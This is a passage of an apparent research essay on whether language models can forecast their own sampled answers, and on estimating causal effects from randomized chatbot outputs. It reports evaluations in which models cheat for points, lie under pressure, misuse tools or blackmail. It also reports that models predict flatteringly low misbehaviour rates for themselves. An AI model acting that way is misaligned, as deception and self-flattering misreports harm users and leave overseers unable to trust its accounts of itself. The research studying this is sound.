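The temperature is also outside the network, because the sampler applies it to logits the network has already computed. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a distribution with an entropy (a measure of how spread out it is) of 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5, 1.20 at temperature 1 and 1.47 at temperature 2. The network does the same calculation in all three cases, so it cannot report the output distribution unless the settings are in the prompt or can be inferred from earlier text.

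A wrong forecast can have two causes. The model may not know its own distribution, as when it says that it would have refused although compliance was more likely. Better training might correct this. Or the model may have been asked for a fact that the distribution does not contain, such as which answer the random numbers of that particular run would have produced. More self-knowledge would not correct this second kind of error.

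Those who hold the noise fixed treat "I would have helped you" as a claim about one particular run, and the model can't know whether it is true. On Beckers's view, there is nothing more specific to know than the 60 percent chance that the model would have helped, so the most accurate reply is "I would probably have helped you, but I might have refused."

### Predicting one property of a short answer

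Much of the later research responds to an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), in which models predicted properties of their own answers. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". Models also predicted whether a number they gave would be even and whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They were asked for a property because a model asked for its whole output could ignore the hypothetical and simply answer the prompt inside it. The models had to predict without written reasoning, and each prediction was checked against the model's own answer at temperature 0 in a separate chat.

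Before any extra training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On kinds of prompts not in the training data, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. Since the target was fixed, sampling noise doesn't explain the remaining errors.

To test whether the improvement came from patterns in the examples that any model could learn, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8 percent. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 percent accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 percent. In a separate test, more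 data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning included no hypothetical questions. They then asked the model for forecasts again. Where its behaviour had changed, the forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

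Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the distribution of their answers as well as the top answer. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 20 answers and 20 forecasts at temperature 1. If a model answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should forecast "a" as the second letter 70 percent of the time and "e" 30 percent. On a task where models continued lists of animals, the average error fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 afterwards. A model trained on the other model's behaviour still had an average error of 21.3.

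The training examples all came from temperature 0, so they contained no information about how likely the other answers were. Some of the agreement may still be a by-product of uncertainty, because when a prompt's answers are widely spread, the top answer is hard to guess, and a model predicting it will spread its guesses too. But this effect should have helped the other model as well. The figures are for one dataset and one property, and Llama improved less on other properties.

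Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While processing the question, the network internally computes the word it would have written and then extracts the second letter. This would explain why the method failed for longer answers. The trained models did not beat the simple baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. They also had no special advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent. Whether a model would help with the filing cabinet after a page of reasoning is probably one of the harder things for it to predict.

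The trained models were also tested on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024 to measure models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Training improved their scores on its "Predict Tokens" task, which is similar to the training task, but did not consistently improve their scores on the other tasks.

*Looking Inward* does not establish what models can do without fine-tuning. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the models in *Looking Inward* needed fine-tuning to show strong signs of introspection. It also controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are, because a model can predict a near-copy of itself well without any special access.

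Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a higher standard by requiring both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They accept that Binder's result meets the first condition, but a model that runs its ordinary processing on the inner prompt and reads off the result does not meet the second. They note that a model classifying the sentiment of a sentence also reads out its internal states, which nobody calls introspection.

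This is a fair objection to the word "introspection", but it doesn't make the forecasts less useful. Self-simulation may even be the best way to forecast an answer, since it uses the same process that would produce it.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues re-examine studies in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues instead derived the labels from a direction in the model's activity that had no connection with the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell to about what they would get by always guessing the most common label. A model's forecast of its own answer can likewise be right for reasons that have nothing to do with that particular model. For example, if a model says that it would refuse to help build a bomb, it may only be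 describing what almost any AI assistant would do.

### Forecasts from models without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without further training. In one task, the models received a question and had to predict the k-th word of their normal answer "at temperature 0", without thinking step by step. Stating the temperature in the prompt gives the task one correct answer. The models predicted the exact word in 38 to 60 percent of cases. It is unclear how hard the task was, because the main text gives the range of k as 1 to 10 and the appendix gives it as 1 to 3. The first word can be read directly from the next-token distribution, but the tenth depends on nine earlier choices.

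Across all four tasks in the benchmark, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). This is some evidence of privileged access without training on self-prediction. It is weaker than Binder's evidence because the other models had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting.

Another task asked models for probabilities on 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, on which three other models disagreed. A model reasoned about each dilemma ten times, ending each time with a probability for each option, and the average of these probabilities was the target. In separate runs without reasoning, the same model either answered the dilemma directly or predicted what it would conclude after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions had a much lower KL divergence from the target than its direct answers did.

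This task tests whether the model can predict what it will say about its probabilities, rather than its distribution of answers in the sense used so far. A model might state 0.6 for option A in all ten runs but choose A in all ten if it had to act. Its average stated probability for A would then be 0.6, while its probability of choosing A would be 1. To test whether the model can predict its choices, the researchers would have to let it choose many times.

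KL divergence might also exaggerate the improvement. If the target is 0.6, a direct answer of 0.95 has a KL divergence of 0.56 from the target, while an uninformative forecast of 0.5 has only 0.02. Asking a model to predict its future conclusion may just make its probabilities less extreme, which would improve the score even if the forecasts contained no information about where its reasoning would lead. Comparing them with a constant forecast of 0.5 would help separate this effect from successful prediction.

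Naphade and colleagues also investigated how self-prediction could arise from ordinary training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 questions with words picked at random from a list of 50. They then asked it to predict its first or second word, limiting its output to the same 50 words. Its predictions improved, although it was never trained to make them. This may be a very simple form of self-simulation, in which the question inside the prompt triggers the same word whether the model is answering or predicting.

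### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state is a cause of the description. Their example was a model that wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and the fever is a cause of what they say, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation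 or less.

They repeated the elephant experiment with two GPT and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature.

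In a second study, Song and colleagues took the sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with judgements by the same model in a new chat and by the other models. These outside judges ran at temperature 0 and saw the sentence and a description of the request. No method did better than chance, and the models were no better at judging themselves than at judging one another. The self-judgements were at a disadvantage because they were generated in the same run as the sentence, and so at the same temperature, which was sometimes as high as 2. But the same model did no better when it judged the sentence in a new chat at temperature 0.

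The dispute is partly about terminology, but the example is also an odd test of self-knowledge, because any correct answer has to come from the text. The definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) excludes such cases because it requires the internal state to influence the report without going through the model's sampled outputs.

Still, a model could have an advantage over outsiders in estimating its own temperature. It could do this by tracking how often its less likely tokens appeared, which would be harder for a network with different logits. So the negative result was not inevitable. Either these models don't track this, or one short sentence provides too little evidence.

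### Forecasts of how often

Asking a model how often it would give an answer avoids the limit that random sampling puts on predicting any single answer. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models questions such as "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" Six were small and medium-sized models, and the other six were three frontier models, each tested with reasoning on and off. The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to pushback, factual accuracy, cheating for points, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

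Each evaluation had several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, each condition was a school or university subject, and its rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The models gave their forecasts at temperature 0, while the real rates came from repeated sampling under each evaluation's own settings. This difference in temperature could make all of a model's forecasts too high or too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore mainly looked at the correlation between forecasts and real rates, which measures whether a model can tell in which conditions it misbehaves more. A model that gave the same forecast for every condition got a correlation of 0.

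Sampling noise limits this measure too. If the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 11 points, and measuring each rate adds noise of the same size, even a perfect forecast would correlate with the measured rates at only about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit for every model and evaluation and excluded cases where it was below about 0.71.

| What the forecast is based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
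|---|---|
| A description of the situation; the model is asked about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation; the model is asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions; it is asked about itself | +0.19 |
| The same measured rates, given to a different model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items; the model is asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items; the model is asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
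| The exact test items; average of what other models forecast about themselves | +0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless for predicting a model's behaviour. Showing a model the exact items helped, but it did about as well when asked about AI agents in general. Models' forecasts about themselves had an average correlation of +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The models therefore seem to know mostly how AI assistants behave, rather than how they differ from other assistants.

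The different model in the fourth row was always Claude Sonnet 4, which might just be better at reading such records. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The models benefited no more from reading their own records than from reading the others'.

These failures are more informative on some evaluations than on others. Models find the same subjects difficult, so only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in factual accuracy was specific to a model, and self-knowledge could add little. About 97 percent of the reliable variation in breaking the airline's rules was model-specific, but that evaluation had only seven test conditions, and the forecasting model saw only the start of a long interaction. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could know exactly how it would answer factual questions and still not know how often it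 would be right, because that depends on the answer key. Whether an answer is correct is another fact that the output distribution does not contain.

Asking about "you" changed the forecasts, mostly in a flattering direction. Where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. On the tool-misuse evaluation, every model predicted a rate of zero for itself in every condition.

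One reason may be the word "would". Blandfort and Pawar observe that models asked what they would do tend to state a policy, while models asked about AI agents in general estimate a frequency. In a test of different wordings on the six smaller models, 72 percent of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49 percent when only the subject changed to AI agents in general. A model that blackmails someone in a fifth of runs can be sincere when it states "I would not blackmail anyone" as a policy, but the statement is wrong as a forecast.

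The frontier models showed no clear improvement. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports had a correlation only 0.02 higher than the smaller models' self-reports, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. When models were shown the exact items, their forecasts added a little to what the other models' behaviour already predicted, mainly for demographic bias and pushback. This hints that models have some information specific to themselves, but the gain could also come from reading the items more carefully.

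### Training that changes what it describes

Blandfort and Pawar's results need not contradict Binder's, because the two studies test different abilities. Binder trained models to predict one property of the answer to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models without that training to estimate a rate over many prompts. To compare the two abilities, Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's type of training on four open models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its own sampled responses rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

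They also trained models directly on their measured rates. The target was how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when "yes" was the affirming answer than when "no" was. On held-out categories, the correlation between forecast and behaviour rose for all four models, including from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama. But the training also changed how the models answered, so the measured rates were out of date by the end of training.

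Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's self-descriptions partly reflect its behaviour before training. The results for Qwen2.5-72B fit this conclusion, since its forecasts after training had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. The results for Llama fit less well. Its behaviour changed the most, yet its forecasts matched the new behaviour better (0.93) than the old (0.74). Gemma-4-31B hardly changed, and its forecasts matched both about equally. Repeating the cycle of measuring and training might produce a model that describes itself correctly, but Blandfort and Pawar tried only one round.

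Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that rates are harder for a model to report because no single step of computation contains them. On their account, the network's activity while it reads a prompt already contains what the model will say next, so training only has to connect this to a report. That activity doesn't contain how often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. The hypothesis fits the failures Binder found with longer answers.

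In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) deals with the outdated records by calculating the correct answer from the same run of the network used for training. Geiping trained several open models, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about words earlier in a conversation. The questions included which token was third most likely to come next, what probability the model had given the actual next token, and the entropy of the distribution. The models learned most of these tasks, with varying success, and kept their general abilities.

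This is direct evidence that a network can learn to report parts of its own next-token distribution. Each report describes the distribution before the sampler applies temperature, at a single step in text the model has already read. To forecast whether it would help with the filing cabinet, a model would have to combine thousands of such steps in text that doesn't exist yet.

Geiping also tested near-ties in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Geiping trained the models to report which expert had ranked first. When two experts had nearly equal scores, tiny rounding differences between running a text alone and running it in a batch could change which one ranked first. In these cases the trained model still named one of the two, but its choice between them was a guess. Experts are selected inside the network, whereas a sampler's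 random numbers never enter it, so a model is even less able to identify which of two equally likely answers it would have given.

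## What a randomly drawn answer shows about its effects

Even a perfect forecast of a model's answer would cover only what the model would have said. Whether a user with a locked filing cabinet would then have opened it or still called a locksmith also depends on the user. Redrawing the answer a hundred times doesn't show what the user would have done, because the user never reads the redrawn answers.

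Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, distinguish which output a model would have produced in a given context from how that output would have affected the person who received it. A developer can usually find out the first by rerunning the model, but not the second. To estimate the effect, a developer could have a second language model play the user. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) studies experiments in which generated responses replace or supplement human ones, but someone still has to show that the simulated users react as real ones do.

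An answer that a person did receive is much better evidence, because chance picked it.

### A draw as a small experiment

Suppose pharmacy managers use the same short form to ask a model whether to expect a shortage of a certain medicine. For one common set of entries, the model outputs "shortage" with probability 0.2 and "no shortage" with probability 0.8. A forecast of a shortage could cause one, since the manager may tell customers to stock up. Over a year, 1,000 managers in separate towns submit those entries. Of these, 200 get the answer "shortage", and 120 of their towns have a shortage. The other 800 get "no shortage", and 240 of their towns have a shortage.

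The shortage rate is 0.6 after one answer and 0.3 after the other. The towns differ in many ways that the form leaves out, such as how many elderly people live there, but none of this can influence the draw. On average, the two groups of towns are therefore alike in everything except the answer, as in a medical trial. The difference of 0.3 thus estimates the average effect of answering "shortage" instead of "no shortage", with a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) call each such interaction a micro experiment (an experiment on one person). They point out that chatbots run these all the time without anyone planning to.

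How many uses does it take to notice an effect? Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes/no predictions by coin flip before a model goes into service, and testing whether the outcomes differ. If a and b are the outcome rates after the two predictions, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases, where 3.84 is the threshold of a chi-squared test at the 5 percent level. Rates of 0.6 and 0.3 give about 21 cases per group, while rates of 0.35 and 0.30 give about 674. These figures are on the low side. At this N the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time, and for the pharmacies we would want about 40 per group. The formula also shows how quickly small effects become undetectable, which matters when each case is a patient or a town's medicine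 supply.

### How often the answer made the difference

If the average effect is 0.3, the forecast could have caused shortages in more than 30 percent of the towns and prevented them in others, because some managers who expect a shortage will order extra supplies in time.

There are four kinds of town: those that would have a shortage after either answer, those that would have one only after "shortage", those that would have one only after "no shortage", and those that would never have one. The data tell us that the first two kinds make up 60 percent of towns, and that the first and third make up 30 percent. Many mixtures fit, and these are the two extremes:

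| Kind of town | Fewest shortages caused | Most shortages caused |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage after either answer | 30% | 0% |
| Shortage only after "shortage" | 30% | 60% |
| Shortage only after "no shortage" | 0% | 30% |
| No shortage after either answer | 40% | 10% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general limits. If P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome after one answer and P(y | x′) its probability after the other, then with random assignment

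max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] ≤ share caused ≤ min[P(y | x), 1 − P(y | x′)].

Here the share lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Tian and Pearl prove that these limits can't be narrowed without further assumptions, so adding more pharmacies would not help.

For the 120 towns that were told to expect a shortage and had one, the probability that a town would otherwise have escaped is between 0.3/0.6, or a half, and 1. So the forecast caused between 60 and 120 of those shortages. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk before holding someone responsible for a particular illness. This rule is cautious, because doubling the risk guarantees a probability of at least a half that the exposure caused the illness. The pharmacy forecast exactly doubles the risk, so it would just miss the courts' threshold, even though it may have caused all 120 shortages.

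If the forecast never prevents a shortage, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the limits shrink to exactly 0.3, and the forecast caused 60 of the 120 shortages. This assumption is hard to believe of a warning, because people often issue warnings in the hope that someone will act on them.

A similar problem arises with tokens, because their probabilities alone don't determine the counterfactual, but in that case the sampler's code can resolve it. Here the missing fact is how one town would have responded to an answer it never got. An operator who recorded the seed could establish that a slightly different form would have produced "no shortage" for that town, but still wouldn't know whether the medicine would then have lasted.

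### Prompts with different probabilities

Managers normally submit different entries, and the model's answer is "shortage" more often when the entries look worrying. Suppose 1,000 forms describe a calm market and another 1,000 describe a tight one.

| Market | Probability of "shortage" | Shortages after "shortage" | Shortages after "no shortage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
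| Tight | 0.8 | 640 of 800 | 120 of 200 |

In each market the forecast raises the rate by 20 points. But if we pool the forms, the rate is 74 percent (670 of 900) after "shortage" and 19 percent (210 of 1,100) after "no shortage". Most of that 55-point gap exists because the model usually predicts shortages where they were likely anyway.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. Each use counts as 1/p uses, where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer it delivered. To estimate the shortage rate if all n managers had received answer a, we calculate

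(1/n) Σ Y(i)/p(i),

where the sum runs over the uses that received a, and Y(i) is 1 if a shortage followed and 0 if not. For "shortage" this gives 30/0.1 + 640/0.8, or 1,100 shortages in 2,000 uses, a rate of 55 percent. For "no shortage" it gives 90/0.9 + 120/0.2, or 700 in 2,000, a rate of 35 percent. The difference is 20 points again.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) traces the method to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. It doesn't require a theory of what makes a market tight, because the answer's probability already reflects everything in the prompt that influenced it. The method is less reliable when the model gives a rare answer. If the model gave an answer with a probability of 0.001, that one use counts as 1,000, so a single unusual town can dominate the estimate.

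An answer with zero probability is never delivered, so weighting cannot correct for its absence. At temperature 0, every answer but one has zero probability, and a top-k cut-off can also give answers zero probability at higher temperatures. Statisticians use the term positivity, or overlap, for the requirement that every answer being compared has some chance of being delivered.

### Forecasts that influence what they forecast

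Research on performative prediction, where a prediction changes the outcome it is about, shows how much positivity matters. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with settings θ. In Pearl's terms, this is an interventional distribution.

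Perdomo and colleagues study a company that keeps retraining its model on outcomes the previous version helped to produce. They prove that retraining converges to a stable model, one that is already the best fit to the data it generates, if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the world. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees to a wider range of learning methods.

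Data from a stable model may not show whether its forecasts affect outcomes. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70 percent chance of happening if the forecast is 50 percent, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a tenth of a point to the chance. A forecast of 70 percent raises the chance to 72 percent, retraining raises the forecast to 72 percent, and the process settles at about 72.2 percent, where the forecast equals the chance. But an event that happens 72.2 percent of the time, whatever the forecast, would produce the same data. Only data from the earlier rounds, when the forecast was different, could reveal the influence. Perdomo and colleagues say they are not concerned with estimating such effects.

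Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, take up that question. They want to know the average outcome for a person with features x if someone sets the prediction to ŷ:

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

If the prediction affects the outcome and the model in use is deterministic, the data provably do not determine M without further assumptions. Each x always comes with the same prediction, so a theory in which the outcome depends only on x fits as well as one in which it also depends on the prediction. For example, if the model always predicts 2x and the outcome is always 2x, the outcome could be x plus half the prediction, or it could be 2x whatever the prediction is.

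They also prove that randomness removes the problem. If the old model sometimes predicted ŷ for people like x, the data determine M(x, ŷ). The data therefore also determine what would happen under a new model, as long as it makes only predictions that the old one had some chance of making for the same people. A language model that samples its answers meets this condition for every answer it has a real chance of giving.

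We can also separate a prediction's effect from that of its inputs without randomness, but this requires assumptions about the world. Suppose the model above predicts 2x + x² and the outcome is 2x + x²/2. If we already know that x's direct effect on the outcome is linear, the x²/2 term must come from the prediction, so the outcome is x plus half the prediction. For yes/no predictions, we can compare cases on either side of the model's threshold. If a deterministic model predicts "shortage" when stocks fall below 50 boxes, we can compare pharmacies with 49 and 51 boxes, whose prospects are otherwise nearly the same. Extending the result to a pharmacy with 200 boxes requires assuming that the forecast has the same effect there, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating far from the data.

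Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on census data with simulated effects of predictions. With a deterministic linear model, giving the learning program the old predictions made it worse at anticipating a new model than leaving them out. When they added even a little random noise to the predictions, including them helped. This requires a record of the predictions, which they say few public datasets contain.

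A bank can hardly set interest rates at random to see who defaults, but many chatbots already randomize their answers. Some companies may be uneasy to learn that they have been running an experiment they would never have approved.

### Answers that never repeat

Real forecasts are paragraphs, and two managers are unlikely to receive the same one. An analyst therefore has to group answers, for instance by whether they predict a shortage, and choosing the groups raises the same difficulties as grouping by meaning. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) considers systems that choose a prompt for each user, and evaluates the prompts rather than the resulting text. The same prompt can recur across many users, but this tells us about the effects of prompts rather than of individual answers.

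Athey and colleagues study the effects of a feature of the text, such as whether an appeal for a loan is concrete. Their method requires the program to record at least one answer that a user could have received but didn't, along with its probability relative to the answer the user did receive. The analyst keeps only the pairs that differ in the feature and compares users who got the concrete version with users who got the other one. This deals with hidden differences between users, because chance decided which answer in the pair each user received. People who ask about homework, for example, may get more factual answers and also use a chatbot more, which could otherwise make facts look engaging even if they aren't.

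Suppose the program draws two answers for each of the 1,000 identical pharmacy forms and shows only the first. In about 160 uses it shows "shortage" and holds back "no shortage", and in another 160 it does the reverse. Shortages follow in about 96 uses of the first group and 48 of the second, which again gives rates of 0.6 and 0.3. No weights are needed, because when two answers are independent draws from one distribution, either is equally likely to come first, however rare it is. Athey and colleagues suggest weighting such pairs by the two texts' probabilities, but this seems to correct for an imbalance that isn't there. Dividing by those probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, would give an effect of about 1.3, and a difference between two rates can't exceed 1. The weights are appropriate when a program fixes the pair in advance and then picks one of the two with unequal probabilities.

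If the program recorded no alternative, the analyst can rerun the original prompts to estimate how often the model produces the feature, then use inverse-probability weighting. Inverting the estimated frequency makes the weights too large on average. If the true probability p is 0.2 and the estimates are 0.1 and 0.3 equally often, the weights average 6.7 instead of 5. Athey and colleagues avoid this by rerunning the prompt until the feature value that the user received has appeared r times. The number of runs divided by r then averages exactly 1/p. With p = 0.2 and r = 5, this takes 25 runs on average. They exclude prompts where p is close to 0 or 1, so the result no longer covers users for whom the model's answer was almost certain.

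The reruns must come from the same system as the original answer. Athey and colleagues propose a way to check this without access to the servers. Among prompts where about 20 percent of the reruns mention a shortage, about 20 percent of the delivered answers should mention one too.

Even a perfect estimate measures the effect of a feature together with whatever the model usually writes alongside it. If forecasts of a shortage usually include the advice to "order now", the 30-point effect may come from the advice. This is fine for a developer deciding whether the model should predict shortages more readily, since the advice will come along too, but it is a problem for a psychologist who wants to know what the prediction alone does. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate texts that vary in a chosen feature and find that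 simple comparisons are still badly biased, because the feature is entangled with the rest of the text. They reduce the bias with a statistical adjustment.

### Retries, spillovers and longer conversations

Users can undo the randomization by asking again. Suppose the forecast has no effect. Half of the 1,000 managers have reasons to worry that are not on the form, and 60 percent of their towns will have a shortage, compared with 20 percent of the others. The worried managers regenerate the answer until it is "shortage", while the others accept the first one. 600 managers then have "shortage" on their screens, and 53 percent of their towns have a shortage, compared with 20 percent for the remaining 400. The forecast appears to raise the rate by 33 points. If we instead sort the managers by the first answer they received, the rate is 40 percent in both groups. The log therefore has to keep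 the first answer, so that comparing users by it measures the effect of receiving it, whatever they did next.

A similar problem arises when readers choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of readers who like concise prose, pick a model known for it, and rate its summaries highly. Although each summary is sampled at random, the readers chose the model, so comparing the ratings of two models mixes the quality of the summaries with the tastes of their readers.

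The answer given in one use must also not affect the outcomes of other uses. If all 1,000 pharmacies buy from one wholesaler, the 200 managers who were told to expect a shortage may empty the warehouse and cause shortages for the other 800. The difference between the groups is then little help in predicting what would happen if every manager, or none, were told to expect a shortage. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make the same distinction between changing one person's prediction and deploying a new model for everyone. One remedy is to randomize whole groups. *Just Trial Once* (2025) describes medical trials that assign some hospitals to use a prediction model and others to go without. But these trials typically don't randomize the predictions, so they measure the effect of having the model, not the effect of any particular answer.

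When these conditions hold, even redraws that nobody reads are useful. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomized experiment and a program that reruns the models are enough to estimate how well each model would do. The experiment shows what follows each kind of output, and the reruns show how often each model produces it. In the pharmacy example, suppose a new version of the model answers "shortage" to the same form half the time. The predicted shortage rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45 percent, compared with 36 percent for the old version. This prediction doesn't require delivering the new version's answers, as long as they resemble answers already delivered. If the new version tells managers to ration the medicine, which the old one never did, the experiment has no data on what happens next.

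The proof covers only a single exchange. In a longer conversation, the second prompt depends on how the user reacted to the first answer, and a rerun has no user to react. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) studies a case where this limit applies, a health coach that talks to people over many turns. It estimates from the logs how likely each of the coach's choices was, weights the choices accordingly, and evaluates each turn separately. It does not claim an unbiased estimate of the coach's long-term value.
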